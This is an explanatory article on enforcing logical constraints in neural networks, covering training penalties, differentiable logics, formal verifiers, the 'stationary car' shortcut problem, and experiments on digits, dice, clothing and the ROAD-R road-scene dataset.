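# Logical constraints in neural network training and what guaranteed satisfaction is worth for trust

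## What a constraint is, how it is enforced, and what a guarantee covers

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, scores its errors with a formula called the loss, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the score. Nobody specifies the resulting behaviour beforehand, so a network that does well on its examples can still give an answer that any designer would have forbidden, such as that a traffic light is red and green at once. A logical constraint is a stated rule that forbids such answers.

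In 1989 Shavlik and Towell turned hand-written rules into a network, with input neurons for the facts, hidden neurons for intermediate conclusions and output neurons for final ones, and then trained it on data. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, a survey by Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), reports that the training often corrupted the rules. The field's terms therefore distinguish between encouraging a network to follow a rule and ensuring that it does. A soft constraint is a rule that designers add to the loss as a penalty, which makes violations rarer but still possible. A hard constraint is a rule that the model cannot break on any input in a stated range. A guarantee is a proof that a constraint holds for every input in such a range, under stated assumptions.

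### The general form

Write f for the network, x for an input and f(x) for the output. Most constraints then fit one pattern:

*For every input x in a range X, if x meets condition P, the output f(x) meets condition C.*

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) applies this pattern to the controller of a small gliding drone that should descend along a straight line. The input x consists of six numbers: two velocities, the pitch angle, its rate of change, and two position coordinates. The output is a number between 0.181 and 0.193 that sets the position of the drone's centre of mass, which tips the nose up or down. Under one rule, if the drone is far above the line, the output must be at least 0.187, so that the drone pitches down. Here P is "far above the line", C is "at least 0.187", and X is the set of inputs for which the designers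 want the rule to hold.

The range X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so no list of tests can cover it. It may be global, such as all readings a sensor can produce, or local, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most 0.1 in the brightness of each pixel. A wider range is not always better. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, and how a network classifies them does not matter.

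Condition P can be empty, in which case the constraint applies only to the outputs. Giunchiglia and colleagues use the example of an image classifier with separate yes-or-no outputs for "shark", "trout" and "fish". Sharks and trout are both fish, and no shark is a trout. These rules exclude four of the eight possible combinations of outputs. The other four are admissible predictions, meaning they break no constraint: none of the labels, fish only, fish and shark, and fish and trout. For a photograph of a shark, only "fish and shark" is correct.

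Condition C often excludes a few bad outputs and allows the rest. A designer may know which manoeuvre would be dangerous without knowing which one is best. Some rules need a pattern with two inputs instead of one. For example, if two houses differ only in floor area, the predicted price of the larger should not be lower.

A specification is a formal statement of what someone wants to guarantee, and it can fail to capture what they meant. Suppose they want a dog classifier that stays correct when a photograph is changed slightly. They can specify changes in brightness, but they would also want it to handle changes in contrast, rotation, filters and white balance, and the list has no natural end. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification.

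### Where a rule can enter

Designers can enforce a rule in four places, most commonly in the training loss, where they add a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. The resulting constraint is soft for two reasons. Training lowers the sum of the penalty and the prediction error, so a small violation can remain if it improves predictions. Training also computes the penalty only at the finitely many inputs it visits.

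A rule can also be built into the output layer, the last step of the computation. A network for the fish example might predict only "shark" and "trout", and a fixed final step would then switch on "fish" whenever either is on. No setting of the weights can make the network output "shark" without "fish", so the rule is hard even if the network has learned to recognise sharks badly.

Another approach runs a solver during training, so that the network learns using the solver's answers. A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. Finally, engineers can check the network after training with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the network satisfies a specification or to find a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the specification. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they repair or retrain the network and run the verifier again.

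Enforcing a constraint in more than one of these places can work well. For example, a penalty during training gives no proof, but it can produce a network that a verifier can later prove something about.

### Tests, attacks and proofs

Evidence that a network obeys a rule varies widely in strength. The weakest kind is a test, in which engineers run the network on sample inputs and count violations. An attack is a more demanding check that searches for a counterexample, usually by gradient steps. It starts from some input in X, calculates which small change would bring the output closest to a violation, makes that change, moves the input back into X if it has left, and repeats. Using several random starting points makes the attack more likely to find a counterexample if one exists.

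A network can satisfy a rule on most randomly changed inputs and still violate it on most inputs chosen by an attack. Flinkow and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits in the ordinary way, and it labelled 99.30 percent of test images correctly. They then checked a stability rule: when no pixel changes by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, no output should change by more than 0.05. The network satisfied this rule on 85.64 percent of samples when the pixel changes were random, but on only 0.49 percent when an attack chose them. The drone controller, before any training on rules, satisfied the "far above the line" rule on 96.88 percent of random samples and 34.38 percent of attacked ones.

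A successful attack refutes a claim about every input by finding a counterexample, but a failed attack does not prove the claim. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) attacked their networks and also ran a verifier on them. One rule required that small changes to a picture of clothing never make a footwear label score higher than the correct label, and that small changes to a picture of footwear never make a clothing label do so. For one training method, the attack failed on 99.8 percent of test images. On a random subset of those images, the verifier proved the rule in 31.0 percent of cases and ran out of time in 36.6 percent. In the remaining third or so, it found counterexamples, nearly all of which the attack had missed.

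Verifiers draw on two older tools from logic, SAT solvers and SMT solvers. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and either finds values that make the formula true or shows that none exist. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that can also contain statements from a mathematical theory, such as the inequality x + 3y ≤ 10 over real numbers.

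To use such a solver, a verifier translates the whole network into a formula and adds the conditions that the input lies in X and meets P, and that the output violates C. If the solver finds values that satisfy everything, those values are a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, the constraint holds throughout X. The network's non-linear steps make this difficult. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each ReLU splits the problem into two cases, so n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ combinations, and a solver is practical only if it can rule out most of them early.

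### Interval bounds for one neuron

Interval bounds can provide a proof with less computation. They are lower and upper limits on each neuron's value, which a program computes layer by layer from limits on the inputs. For example, a neuron might multiply its first input by 1 and its second by −2 and add the results, with the first input in [0.4, 0.6] and the second in [0.1, 0.3].

The sum x₁ − 2x₂ is smallest when x₁ is as small and x₂ as large as possible, because x₂ has a negative weight. This gives 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.2. The sum is largest when x₁ is as large and x₂ as small as possible, which gives 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to both ends of [−0.2, 0.4] gives the bounds on the neuron's output, [0, 0.4].

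These two short calculations prove the constraint "the output is at most 0.5" for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. They don't prove "the output is at most 0.3", in this case because that constraint is false. The inputs 0.6 and 0.1 produce 0.4.

In larger networks a missing proof is harder to interpret, because interval bounds can be much too wide. Albarghouthi gives the example of a tiny network that takes one input x, computes −x in one neuron, and adds the two. The result is always 0. But for x in [0, 1], the interval method adds [0, 1] and [−1, 0] to get [−1, 1], because it doesn't track that both terms come from the same x. This excess width accumulates over many layers, until the bounds are still correct but too wide to be useful.

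One remedy is to split the range of x and calculate bounds for each piece separately. The same calculation gives [−0.5, 0.5] both for x in [0, 0.5] and for x in [0.5, 1], so a single split halves the error. This method is called branch and bound. The strongest verifiers combine it with carefully chosen splits and bounds that track some relations between neurons.

Verifiers do better than the 2ⁿ cases might suggest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual contest on networks with between a few hundred and 138 million weights. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the main track, proving 1,982 constraints and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Size is only part of the difficulty, however. On six image classifiers of moderate size, trained with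 the aim of making them provably stable, the same tool left 2,994 of 60,000 problems undecided after 1,000 seconds each, including 14 percent of those for one classifier.

A verifier's proof also depends on assumptions. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step, so a constraint that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic can fail in the deployed network. The organisers met this problem when judging counterexamples, and they put those that violated the constraint only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category.

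Verifiers are software and have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the competition's fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. One way to catch such errors is to plant a counterexample in a network and check whether a verifier still "proves" the constraint. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains networks with planted counterexamples that strong attacks fail to find. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

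### The car that always stops

A model may be worthless even if the proof is sound, the arithmetic is exact and the rule holds on all of X. *Logic and Neural Networks*, a report by Belle, Benedikt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar, mentions a self-driving car that should always stop completely when facing a human. The constraint is "if there is a pedestrian, stop". A model that outputs "stop" on every input meets condition C whatever the camera shows, so it satisfies the constraint everywhere. A verifier could confirm this quickly, but the car would never drive.

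An "if … then" rule is violated only when the first part is true and the second is false. A model can therefore satisfy it by always making the second part true, as the stationary car does, or by always making the first part false. The model can control the first part because nobody can express "there is a pedestrian" as a condition on pixel brightness. Designers in practice refer instead to a concept, a named intermediate quantity such as "pedestrian present" that the network itself extracts from the image. The rule becomes "if the model sets 'pedestrian present' to true, it outputs 'stop'". A model that always sets "pedestrian present" to false satisfies this rule without ever braking for a pedestrian.

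Training can discourage such solutions in two ways, though neither is part of the guarantee. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) presents a loss designed to do this. By the paper's own account, the method depends on the quality of the hand-written formulas. Ordinary training data also help, because a car that never moves scores badly on examples of normal driving.

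Each added rule shrinks the set of admissible predictions. "If the road is clear, do not stop" rules out the stationary car, and further rules could deal with cyclists, rain and roadworks. But a list that left only correct driving would be a complete definition of correct driving, and people train networks for exactly the tasks they cannot define. Albarghouthi makes this point about recognising cats and translating English into Hindi, where full correctness cannot be proved because there is no mathematical statement of it.

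A guarantee covers the rule and whatever follows from it logically. If the model provably outputs "stop" for every input in X that shows a pedestrian, and "stop" excludes "accelerate", then it never outputs "accelerate" for those inputs. The proof that the single neuron's output is at most 0.4 also covers any smaller range within the original input range and any higher limit. It does not cover a first input of 0.7, which gives an output of 0.5 when the second input is 0.1. A proof about the car's model also does not show that the brakes work or that the car stops in time.

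The guarantee can still be very valuable when one kind of error is far worse than all others, because a proof that excludes that error may matter more than a percentage point of accuracy. How much more it matters depends on the rule and on whether P and C correspond to the real-world things their names suggest.

### Three questions about trust

Someone deciding whether to trust a model usually wants to know whether it obeys the rule, whether it is usually right, and why it gives a particular output. Each question needs its own evidence, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

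Engineers establish that a network obeys a constraint by proving it or, if they can't, they look for violations with attacks and tests. To estimate how often the network is right, they measure its accuracy on examples it did not see in training, and the figure holds for inputs that resemble those examples. The digit classifier was right 99.30 percent of the time but broke its stability rule under almost every attack, whereas the stationary car obeys its rule but usually does the wrong thing.

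As Albarghouthi notes, constraints of the kind described here concern the relation between a network's input and output and leave open how the network arrives at its answer. They therefore do not explain why a model produces its outputs. Two networks with entirely different internal workings can satisfy the same constraint, and the same proof method may succeed on both.

"Explanation" covers two different things. An explanation of one decision would identify what in the input led to the output, and what would have had to differ for the output to change. The neuron from before, with inputs 0.5 and 0.2, outputs 0.1. The first input contributed 0.5 and the second subtracted 0.4, and if the second had been above 0.25, the output would have been zero. For large networks, widely used methods such as SHAP and LIME produce a score of this kind for each input feature. Participants in the seminar that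 Belle and colleagues describe judged that these methods offer partial insights, and warned that scores based on gradients can be brittle or too local to carry over to new cases.

An account of the whole mechanism would have to identify what the parts of the network compute and how they combine, in enough detail for a reader to predict the output on untried inputs, including the network's mistakes. For the neuron, one sentence is enough: it outputs the first input minus twice the second if the result is positive, and zero otherwise. A network with millions of weights also has a complete formula, but nobody can predict the network's output by reading the list of weights.

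The interval calculation used both weights mechanically and returned a limit without needing the one-sentence description. But a person who has that description can see at once that the output is highest when the first input is at its highest and the second at its lowest, and can write down the limit of 0.4 without computing the rest. Understanding a mechanism can therefore shorten a proof about it, even when the proof doesn't require that understanding.

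## Rules as training penalties for clothing, dice and digits

A designer can add a penalty to training without knowing how the network works inside. They only have to translate the rule into a number that measures the violation. Researchers call such a translation scheme a differentiable logic, because the number must have a gradient, the set of slopes that the training algorithm uses to adjust each weight.

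In May 2026 Flinkow and colleagues compared seven of these logics. They trained small networks on pictures of clothing, dice and handwritten digits, then attacked the networks and ran a verifier on them. Researchers usually stop after the attack, so the comparison shows how much an attack alone can miss.

### From a formula to a number

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues, 2019) defines a logic, also called DL2, based on comparisons between numbers. The penalty for the statement a ≤ b is max(0, a − b), which is zero if the statement is true and otherwise equals the amount by which a exceeds b. "And" adds the penalties of its parts, and "or" multiplies them.

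Flinkow and Monahan (2026), in *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, apply this to the rule 5 ≤ f(x) ≤ 10, which is short for "5 ≤ f(x) and f(x) ≤ 10". The penalty is

max(0, 5 − f(x)) + max(0, f(x) − 10).

If f(x) is 12, the first term is 0 and the second is 2, so the penalty is 2. An output of 13 would have a penalty of 3, so training pushes the output down. If f(x) is 7, both terms are zero and the penalty has no effect. Multiplication suits "or" because a product is zero if any factor is zero. For "f(x) ≤ 5 or f(x) ≥ 10", the penalty is 1 × 4 = 4 for an output of 6 and zero for an output of 5.

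Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, start from probabilities instead. They treat each output as the probability that a label is on. Their semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the labels obey the rule when each is switched on or off independently with its own probability.

Suppose a network gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and "green" 0.6, and the rule is that exactly one of them is on. Red alone has probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and green alone has 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The rule holds with probability 0.44, so the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. Lowering green to 0.5 would raise that probability to 0.50 and reduce the loss to 0.69. The loss favours the colour the network already rates as more likely, whether or not the light is red.

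Semantic loss depends only on which combinations a rule admits, so two ways of writing the same rule always give the same loss, whereas in DL2 stating a rule twice doubles the penalty. But computing semantic loss requires a sum over all admissible combinations, and there can be many. Xu and colleagues compile the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which gives the loss in time proportional to the circuit's size, though for some rules building the circuit is itself hard.

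They tested the method on shortest paths in a 4-by-4 grid with some edges missing, where the network decides for each edge whether it is on the path. Without the penalty, 85.91 percent of these decisions were correct, but only 6.99 percent of the outputs formed a path between the right two points. The penalty raised that share to 69.89 percent. The share of completely correct answers rose from 5.62 to 28.51 percent, although single decisions became slightly less accurate. When the task was to predict how people rank four kinds of sushi, the penalty raised the share of outputs that were valid rankings from 2.72 to 55.28 percent.

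### Fuzzy logic and missing gradients

Fuzzy logics give every statement a truth value between 0 and 1, and training tries to raise the truth value of the rule. They differ in how they combine the values a and b of two parts:

| Logic | "A and B" | "A or B" | Results for a = 0.8, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 0.4 and 1 |
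| Product | a × b | a + b − a × b | 0.48 and 0.92 |

All three agree with ordinary logic when a and b are 0 or 1, but their gradients differ for values in between. In Gödel logic, if b is 0.6, raising a from 0.8 to 0.9 leaves "A and B" at 0.6, so A gets no gradient and training raises only b. In Łukasiewicz logic, if a is 0.3 and b is 0.5, "A and B" is 0 and stays 0 after any small change, so neither part gets a gradient even though both are far from true. In product logic, the slope for A is b and the slope for B is a, so each part gets a gradient unless the other is 0.

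An "and" is shadow-lifting if improving either part always improves the whole. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, worked out which logics have this property, and used the proof assistant Rocq to check their proofs for the ones that do. They also cite a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no "and" can be shadow-lifting, give "A and A" the same value as A, and give the same result however three parts are grouped. DL2 gives up the requirement that "A and A" have the same value as A.

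Some evidence suggests that the gradients matter in practice. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, trained networks to read digits using only the sums of pairs as labels. The networks read 91.7 percent of digits correctly with product logic, 87.5 percent with Łukasiewicz logic and 82.9 percent with Gödel logic.

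### The search for the worst input

The rules so far concern a single output. To make a rule hold for a whole range of inputs, training has to look for places in the range where it fails. Write θ for the weights, x̂ for a training image and ŷ for its correct label. Let L be the prediction loss, R the penalty from the logic, and ε the radius, meaning the largest allowed change to any pixel. Training then looks for the θ that minimises the average, over all training examples, of

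L(ŷ, f(x̂)) + λ × max R(ŷ, f(x)),

where the maximum runs over all images x within ε of x̂. In each step, an attack first searches near x̂ for an image with a high penalty, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the total. The attack finds a bad image but not necessarily the worst one, so the true maximum may be higher than the value that training sees. Training on interval bounds avoids this particular error, because such bounds never underestimate the maximum.

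The number λ sets how much the rule counts relative to accuracy. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, found it very influential and hard to tune. The 2026 comparison used a formula to reset λ during training so that the rule's gradient was always half as strong as the prediction loss's gradient, instead of tuning λ separately for each logic.

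The shape of the penalty also affects the search. Under the rule f(x) ≤ 5, DL2's penalty is zero wherever the output is 5 or less. An attack that starts from an image with an output of 3 has no slope to follow, even if an image with an output of 6 is nearby. Flinkow and Monahan identify this as a weakness of DL2. Fuzzy logics share it, because any rule that holds has the highest truth value.

### Softening the minimum and maximum

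Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), the new logic in the comparison, lets the penalty go below zero and counts a score of zero or less as true. It turns f(x) ≤ 5 into f(x) − 5, so an output of 3 scores −2, and an attack can still raise the score from there towards a violation.

With scores of this kind, the natural value of "A and B" is the larger of the two, since the rule is only as good as its worst part. But a maximum passes its whole gradient to one part. QLL therefore uses smooth versions, with an adjustable hardness p:

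"A and B" = ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) / p

"A or B" = −ln(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)) / p

As p grows, these approach the ordinary maximum and minimum. Suppose A fails by 2 and B holds with a margin of 1, so a = 2 and b = −1. At p = 1, the "and" is about 2.05, with A getting 95 percent of the gradient and B getting 5 percent. At p = 5, the value is almost exactly 2, and B's share is below one millionth, though never zero.

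Softening distorts the scores. "A and A" scores higher than A alone by (ln 2)/p, which is about 0.69 at p = 1 and 0.14 at p = 5. An "or" can score too low, falling below zero when both of its parts fail slightly. The sign of the score is certain to match the truth of the rule only in the limit of infinite p.

QLL's closest rival is a logic derived from Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a language for rules about signals over time. Like QLL, the derived logic allows negative scores and approximates the maximum smoothly, but its results depend on how one groups the parts of a rule.

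### Surviving an attack and passing a proof

Flinkow and colleagues used two standard collections of small grey images, MNIST for handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST for clothing, each with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. They added 340 colour photographs of dice that they took themselves. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers (which scan an image for local patterns) of four and eight channels. For each logic and rule, they trained five networks from different random starting points, and the figures below are averages of the five.

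They measured constraint satisfaction in two ways. First they attacked each network and counted the test images for which the attack found no counterexample. Then they ran the verifier Marabou on a random subset of test images and counted a case as undecided if Marabou did not finish within 30 seconds.

One rule required the correct digit to keep the highest score when no pixel changes by more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. All figures are percentages:

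| Logic | Accuracy | Survived attack using the logic's own penalty | Survived attack using QLL's penalty | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Product | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

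Product logic ranks among the best methods under the first attack, which found no violation of the rule on 94.3 percent of images. The verifier, Marabou, proved the rule for none. It found counterexamples in 99.5 percent of cases and left only 0.5 percent undecided, so time limits do not explain the gap. The attack had missed these counterexamples because it followed the gradient of product logic's own penalty, which is flat wherever the rule holds. When the researchers attacked the same networks with QLL's penalty, the share of images with no violation found fell to 0.3 percent.

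QLL has the lowest survival rate under the first attack but the highest rate of proof, at 46.0 percent. That rate has a standard deviation of 23.2 points, so it depends heavily on the random starting point. DL2's 10.4 percent has a standard deviation of 21.6 points, roughly what one successful run and four near-failures would produce.

The researchers expected shadow-lifting to help, and the three logics that performed best overall, QLL, STL and DL2, all have it. But product logic also has it and did no better here than Gödel logic. Results for a simpler rule in the same study suggest that the flat penalty matters more. The rule requires only that the correct label's score stay above a fixed threshold. Since it contains no "and" or "or", QLL and STL treat it identically, and DL2 differs from them only by cutting the penalty off at zero. On MNIST at radius 0.1, networks trained with each of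 the three survived their own attack on every test image. The verifier proved the rule in 93.4 percent of cases for QLL and STL but only 24.2 percent for DL2, although the networks' accuracy was nearly equal.

The gap is similar for the rule against confusing clothing with footwear, for which DL2 reached 31.0 percent proved. The paper's introduction gives 97.4 percent for QLL, which is the result at hardness 1 in the appendix's table of full results. The main text's table of selected results reports hardness 5, with 87.2 percent proved and 12.0 percent undecided. The radius is 0.1 in both. QLL stayed between 87.2 and 97.4 percent at all four hardness settings tested, while STL never exceeded 28.4 percent, so QLL's lead does not depend on choosing a favourable setting. Networks trained with QLL at hardness 1 classified 84.4 percent of images correctly, compared with 87.4 percent for networks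 trained without the rule.

On the dice, QLL's advantage over STL nearly disappears. Each photograph shows three faces of a die, and two opposite faces are never visible together. The first rule required that the network never report two opposite faces together when pixels change by up to 4/255. At their best settings, QLL reached 82.9 percent proved satisfaction and STL 82.4 percent, compared with 13.5 percent for DL2 and 12.4 percent for networks trained without the rule.

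A second version required exactly one face from each pair. This rule was proved for 14.7 percent of test photographs with QLL, 10.6 percent with STL and 6.2 percent for networks trained without it. DL2 and the fuzzy logics did worse than training without the rule. These small differences mean little because there were only 68 test photographs, so each accounts for about 1.5 points. But the drop from 82.9 percent in the first version to 14.7 percent in the second is large. A network can satisfy the first version, but not the second, by reporting no faces when the image is difficult.

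### Meeting a rule by avoiding its condition

A network can satisfy any rule of the form "if A, then B" vacuously by never predicting A, just as the car does by never reporting a pedestrian. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* reports an experiment in which ordinary penalties led directly to this outcome.

The researchers removed the labels from all the sixes in MNIST and hoped the network would learn to recognise them from a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. With DL2's penalty, the trained network satisfied the rule on 91.3 percent of sixes but recognised none of them. It satisfied the rule by learning not to classify upside-down sixes as nines. Its overall accuracy was still 89.3 percent, and since about a tenth of the test images are sixes, it must have classified nearly all the other digits correctly, including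 real nines. Semantic loss and three other methods also failed to produce a network that recognised any sixes.

The way DL2 handles "or" helps to explain this. "If A, then B" is logically equivalent to "not A, or B", and DL2 multiplies the penalties for the two parts, so the gradient for B's penalty equals the penalty for "not A". Once the network has almost stopped predicting A, that penalty is close to zero and B gets almost no gradient. In this experiment B is "the image is a 6", which no label supports, so A is much easier to change.

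The paper's remedy replaces the product with a weighted sum, τ × cost(not A) + (1 − τ) × cost(B). Training adjusts τ along with the network's weights. As long as τ is below 1, B keeps a gradient however small the cost of "not A" becomes. The method also balances rule and accuracy automatically. The resulting network recognised 97.7 percent of the sixes and had an overall accuracy of 98.8 percent. On USPS, a different set of handwritten digits, it recognised 75.2 percent of the sixes without further training.

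This success may depend on details of the set-up. When Takemura and Inoue tested the same remedy in July 2026, with 10,000 training examples and five passes through them, the resulting network recognised no 6s. Semantic loss failed most plainly, as its network never recognised a 6 or classified an upside-down 6 as a 9.

Their own method encodes the rules as a matrix and adds a statement, "the rule is broken", which is true when A is true and B is false. Training pushes the value of this statement towards zero. The trained network recognised 92.3 percent of the sixes in MNIST, but only 42.4 percent in USPS. When the researchers hid the nines and reversed the rule, it recognised 65.6 percent of the nines. An older system, DeepStochLog, did better on MNIST in both versions, with 97.7 and 96.2 percent.

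Takemura and Inoue credit their method's success partly to its direct link between each network output and one logical statement. They acknowledge that this cannot be the whole reason, because NeurASP also has such links but failed the test, and DeepStochLog passed it by other means. No remedy has yet worked reliably across these tests. The fault is easy to detect if researchers report how often A is false and how often B is true, as both papers do, instead of relying on the overall compliance rate. A network whose concepts have the wrong meanings is harder to catch, because it can satisfy both parts of a rule.

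### Where penalties help

Penalties remain popular because they are easy to add. They need only an output with a gradient, so they work with any architecture and any kind of data, and they add no computation after training.

These penalties often raise compliance greatly. In their 2025 work on property-driven training, Flinkow and colleagues used DL2 on the digit classifier that had satisfied its stability rule on 0.49 percent of attacked samples. DL2 raised that figure to 92.38 percent and lowered accuracy from 99.30 to 96.96 percent. A fuzzy logic raised compliance by about as much but lowered accuracy to 86.27 percent.

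In the same paper, the gliding drone's controller is given the rule that it should pitch the drone up when the drone is just above its intended line, moving fast and pitching down quickly. After ordinary training, the controller broke this rule on every random sample. After training with DL2, it obeyed the rule on every random sample and on 95.31 percent of attacked samples, but its typical error grew from about 3 to about 10 percent of the output's range. The results on product logic are a reason for caution about the attacked samples, and according to the 2025 paper, methods of this kind give almost no formal guarantees.

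A penalty can also reduce compliance. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* includes a test on photographs in 100 classes, which form 20 groups such as "people". The rule required a network to give each group a probability of either 0 or 100 percent. The DL2 penalty raised compliance from 48.5 to 78.4 percent in one network design but lowered it from 63.0 to 31.2 percent in another. Compliance and accuracy can also improve together. On a task of predicting distances in a graph of 15 points, the paper's own method raised compliance from 43.9 to 69.0 percent and reduced the mean squared error from 8.90 to 7.09.

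The main open question for QLL is whether it scales. Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments purely demonstrative, because the networks, datasets and rules are too small and simple to represent real applications. They chose small networks to make verification feasible, and it still took almost nine days of computing, more than twice as long as training. They also cannot fully explain why QLL works as well as it does, and they have no theorem showing that a low penalty guarantees that a network satisfies the rule. Until someone proves one, each trained network must be verified separately.

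## Labelling road scenes under 243 rules

The experiments with penalties used small pictures and a handful of rules. In *ROAD-R* (2022), Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues took on the more realistic task of describing what other road users are doing in video from a moving car. They wrote 243 rules for these descriptions and measured how often six leading models of the time broke them. They then added a penalty to training, repaired the predictions afterwards, or did both. Because they also tested the penalty and the repair separately, their results show which improves accuracy and which provides the guarantee.

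The videos come from an earlier dataset, ROAD, which contains 22 drives of about eight minutes each. Annotators drew boxes around road users and traffic lights and gave each box labels from a list of 41. Ten labels name agents, such as "pedestrian" or "bus". Another 19 describe actions, such as "brake", "overtake" or "green traffic light", and 12 give locations, such as "junction" or "left pavement". A model has to find the boxes and give every label a score between 0 and 1. It predicts a label if the score is above a threshold the user chooses.

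### Choosing the rules

Of the 243 rules, 214 forbid two labels from appearing together. For example, a traffic light cannot be both red and green, and a bus cannot be a pedestrian. Two rules require that every box have at least one agent and that every agent except a traffic light have a location. The other 27 are "if … then" rules, such as "if an agent is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist".

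The researchers wrote a first list of rules by hand and removed those that followed from others. They then removed every rule that the dataset's own labels broke anywhere. This removed at least one true rule, that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same moment, because some boxes carry both labels by mistake. The researchers also left out norms such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because people on roads ignore them and a model under that constraint would have to mislabel anyone who crossed elsewhere.

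Checking rules against labels can also let a false rule through if the videos don't contradict it. The final list includes "a cyclist cannot brake". The dataset defines "brake" as slowing down with the brake lights lit, and few bicycles have brake lights, which probably explains why no cyclist in the videos has the label. A model that obeys the rule can never report a braking cyclist, however clear the video. Another rule forbids red and amber together, although British traffic lights show this combination just before green. A guarantee that a model obeys these two rules could be sound even though the rules are wrong.

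Together the rules allow 4,985,868 of the 2⁴¹ possible label combinations, or about one in 441,000. That still leaves many ways to be wrong. A model that labelled every box "car", "move away" and "outgoing lane" would obey all 243 rules, even when the box contained a child on a zebra crossing.

### Six models without the rules

Giunchiglia and colleagues first trained six video models in the ordinary way. The models used the same type of detector but combined information from successive frames differently. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90 percent of their predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9 the share reached 99 percent. The correct labels obey every rule, so each prediction that broke one must contain at least one wrong or missing label.

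Every model sometimes reported a light that was both red and green, but such contradictions may be a minority of the violations. A box with no labels breaks only the two rules that require an agent and a location. Most of the models' predictions also broke about two rules, and violations became more common at high thresholds, where fewer labels pass. This suggests that many violations were missing labels.

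The researchers measured accuracy with the frame mean average precision (f-mAP), which is the mean of the average precision for each label, on a scale from 0 to 100. The calculation for one label, such as "bus", starts by sorting all predicted boxes by their score for that label. A box counts as correct if its overlap with an annotated bus is at least 0.5 in the lenient version of the measure, or 0.75 in the strict one. The overlap is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. The average precision is high if the correct boxes come first in the list and few buses are missing from it.

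f-mAP uses a separate list for each label, so it doesn't measure whether the labels of one box fit together. A model can therefore raise its f-mAP without breaking fewer rules. RCGRU, a model that carries a memory from frame to frame, had the highest lenient f-mAP of the six models (30.78), and C2D, a simpler model, had the lowest (27.57). But RCGRU broke the rules more often than C2D.

### Penalty, repair and both together

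For the constrained-loss version, the researchers added a fuzzy-logic penalty of the kind described in the previous section. They tried Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic, each at three weights. The penalties often raised accuracy but never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule.

The constrained-output version corrects each prediction without changing the network, so it works even for a model that its owner cannot retrain. A solver takes the rules and the prediction and searches for the closest prediction that satisfies the rules. In the first variant, the closest prediction is the one that changes the fewest labels. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, but with 41 labels the solver needed only about a millisecond.

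Repairing predictions with the fewest label changes made all six models less accurate. This method ignores how likely each label is to be right. Suppose a network scores "red" at 0.9 and "green" at 0.6, and a rule forbids having both. Removing either label satisfies the rule with one change, so the solver may remove "red" even though it scored higher.

The researchers therefore assigned each change a penalty. The penalty for switching a label off is the model's average precision for that label times its score, and the penalty for switching one on is the average precision times (1 − score). If both colours have an average precision of 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for switching off "red" and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for switching off "green", so the solver switches off "green". This weighted repair never lowered a model's f-mAP.

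The results for RCGRU, which became the best model overall, show what each part contributes:

| Version of RCGRU | f-mAP, lenient | f-mAP, strict | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.78 | 15.98 | at least 92% |
| Penalty only (Łukasiewicz) | 31.78 | 17.26 | no significant reduction |
| Repair with fewest changes | 30.56 | 15.97 | none |
| Weighted repair only | 30.78 | 16.03 | none |
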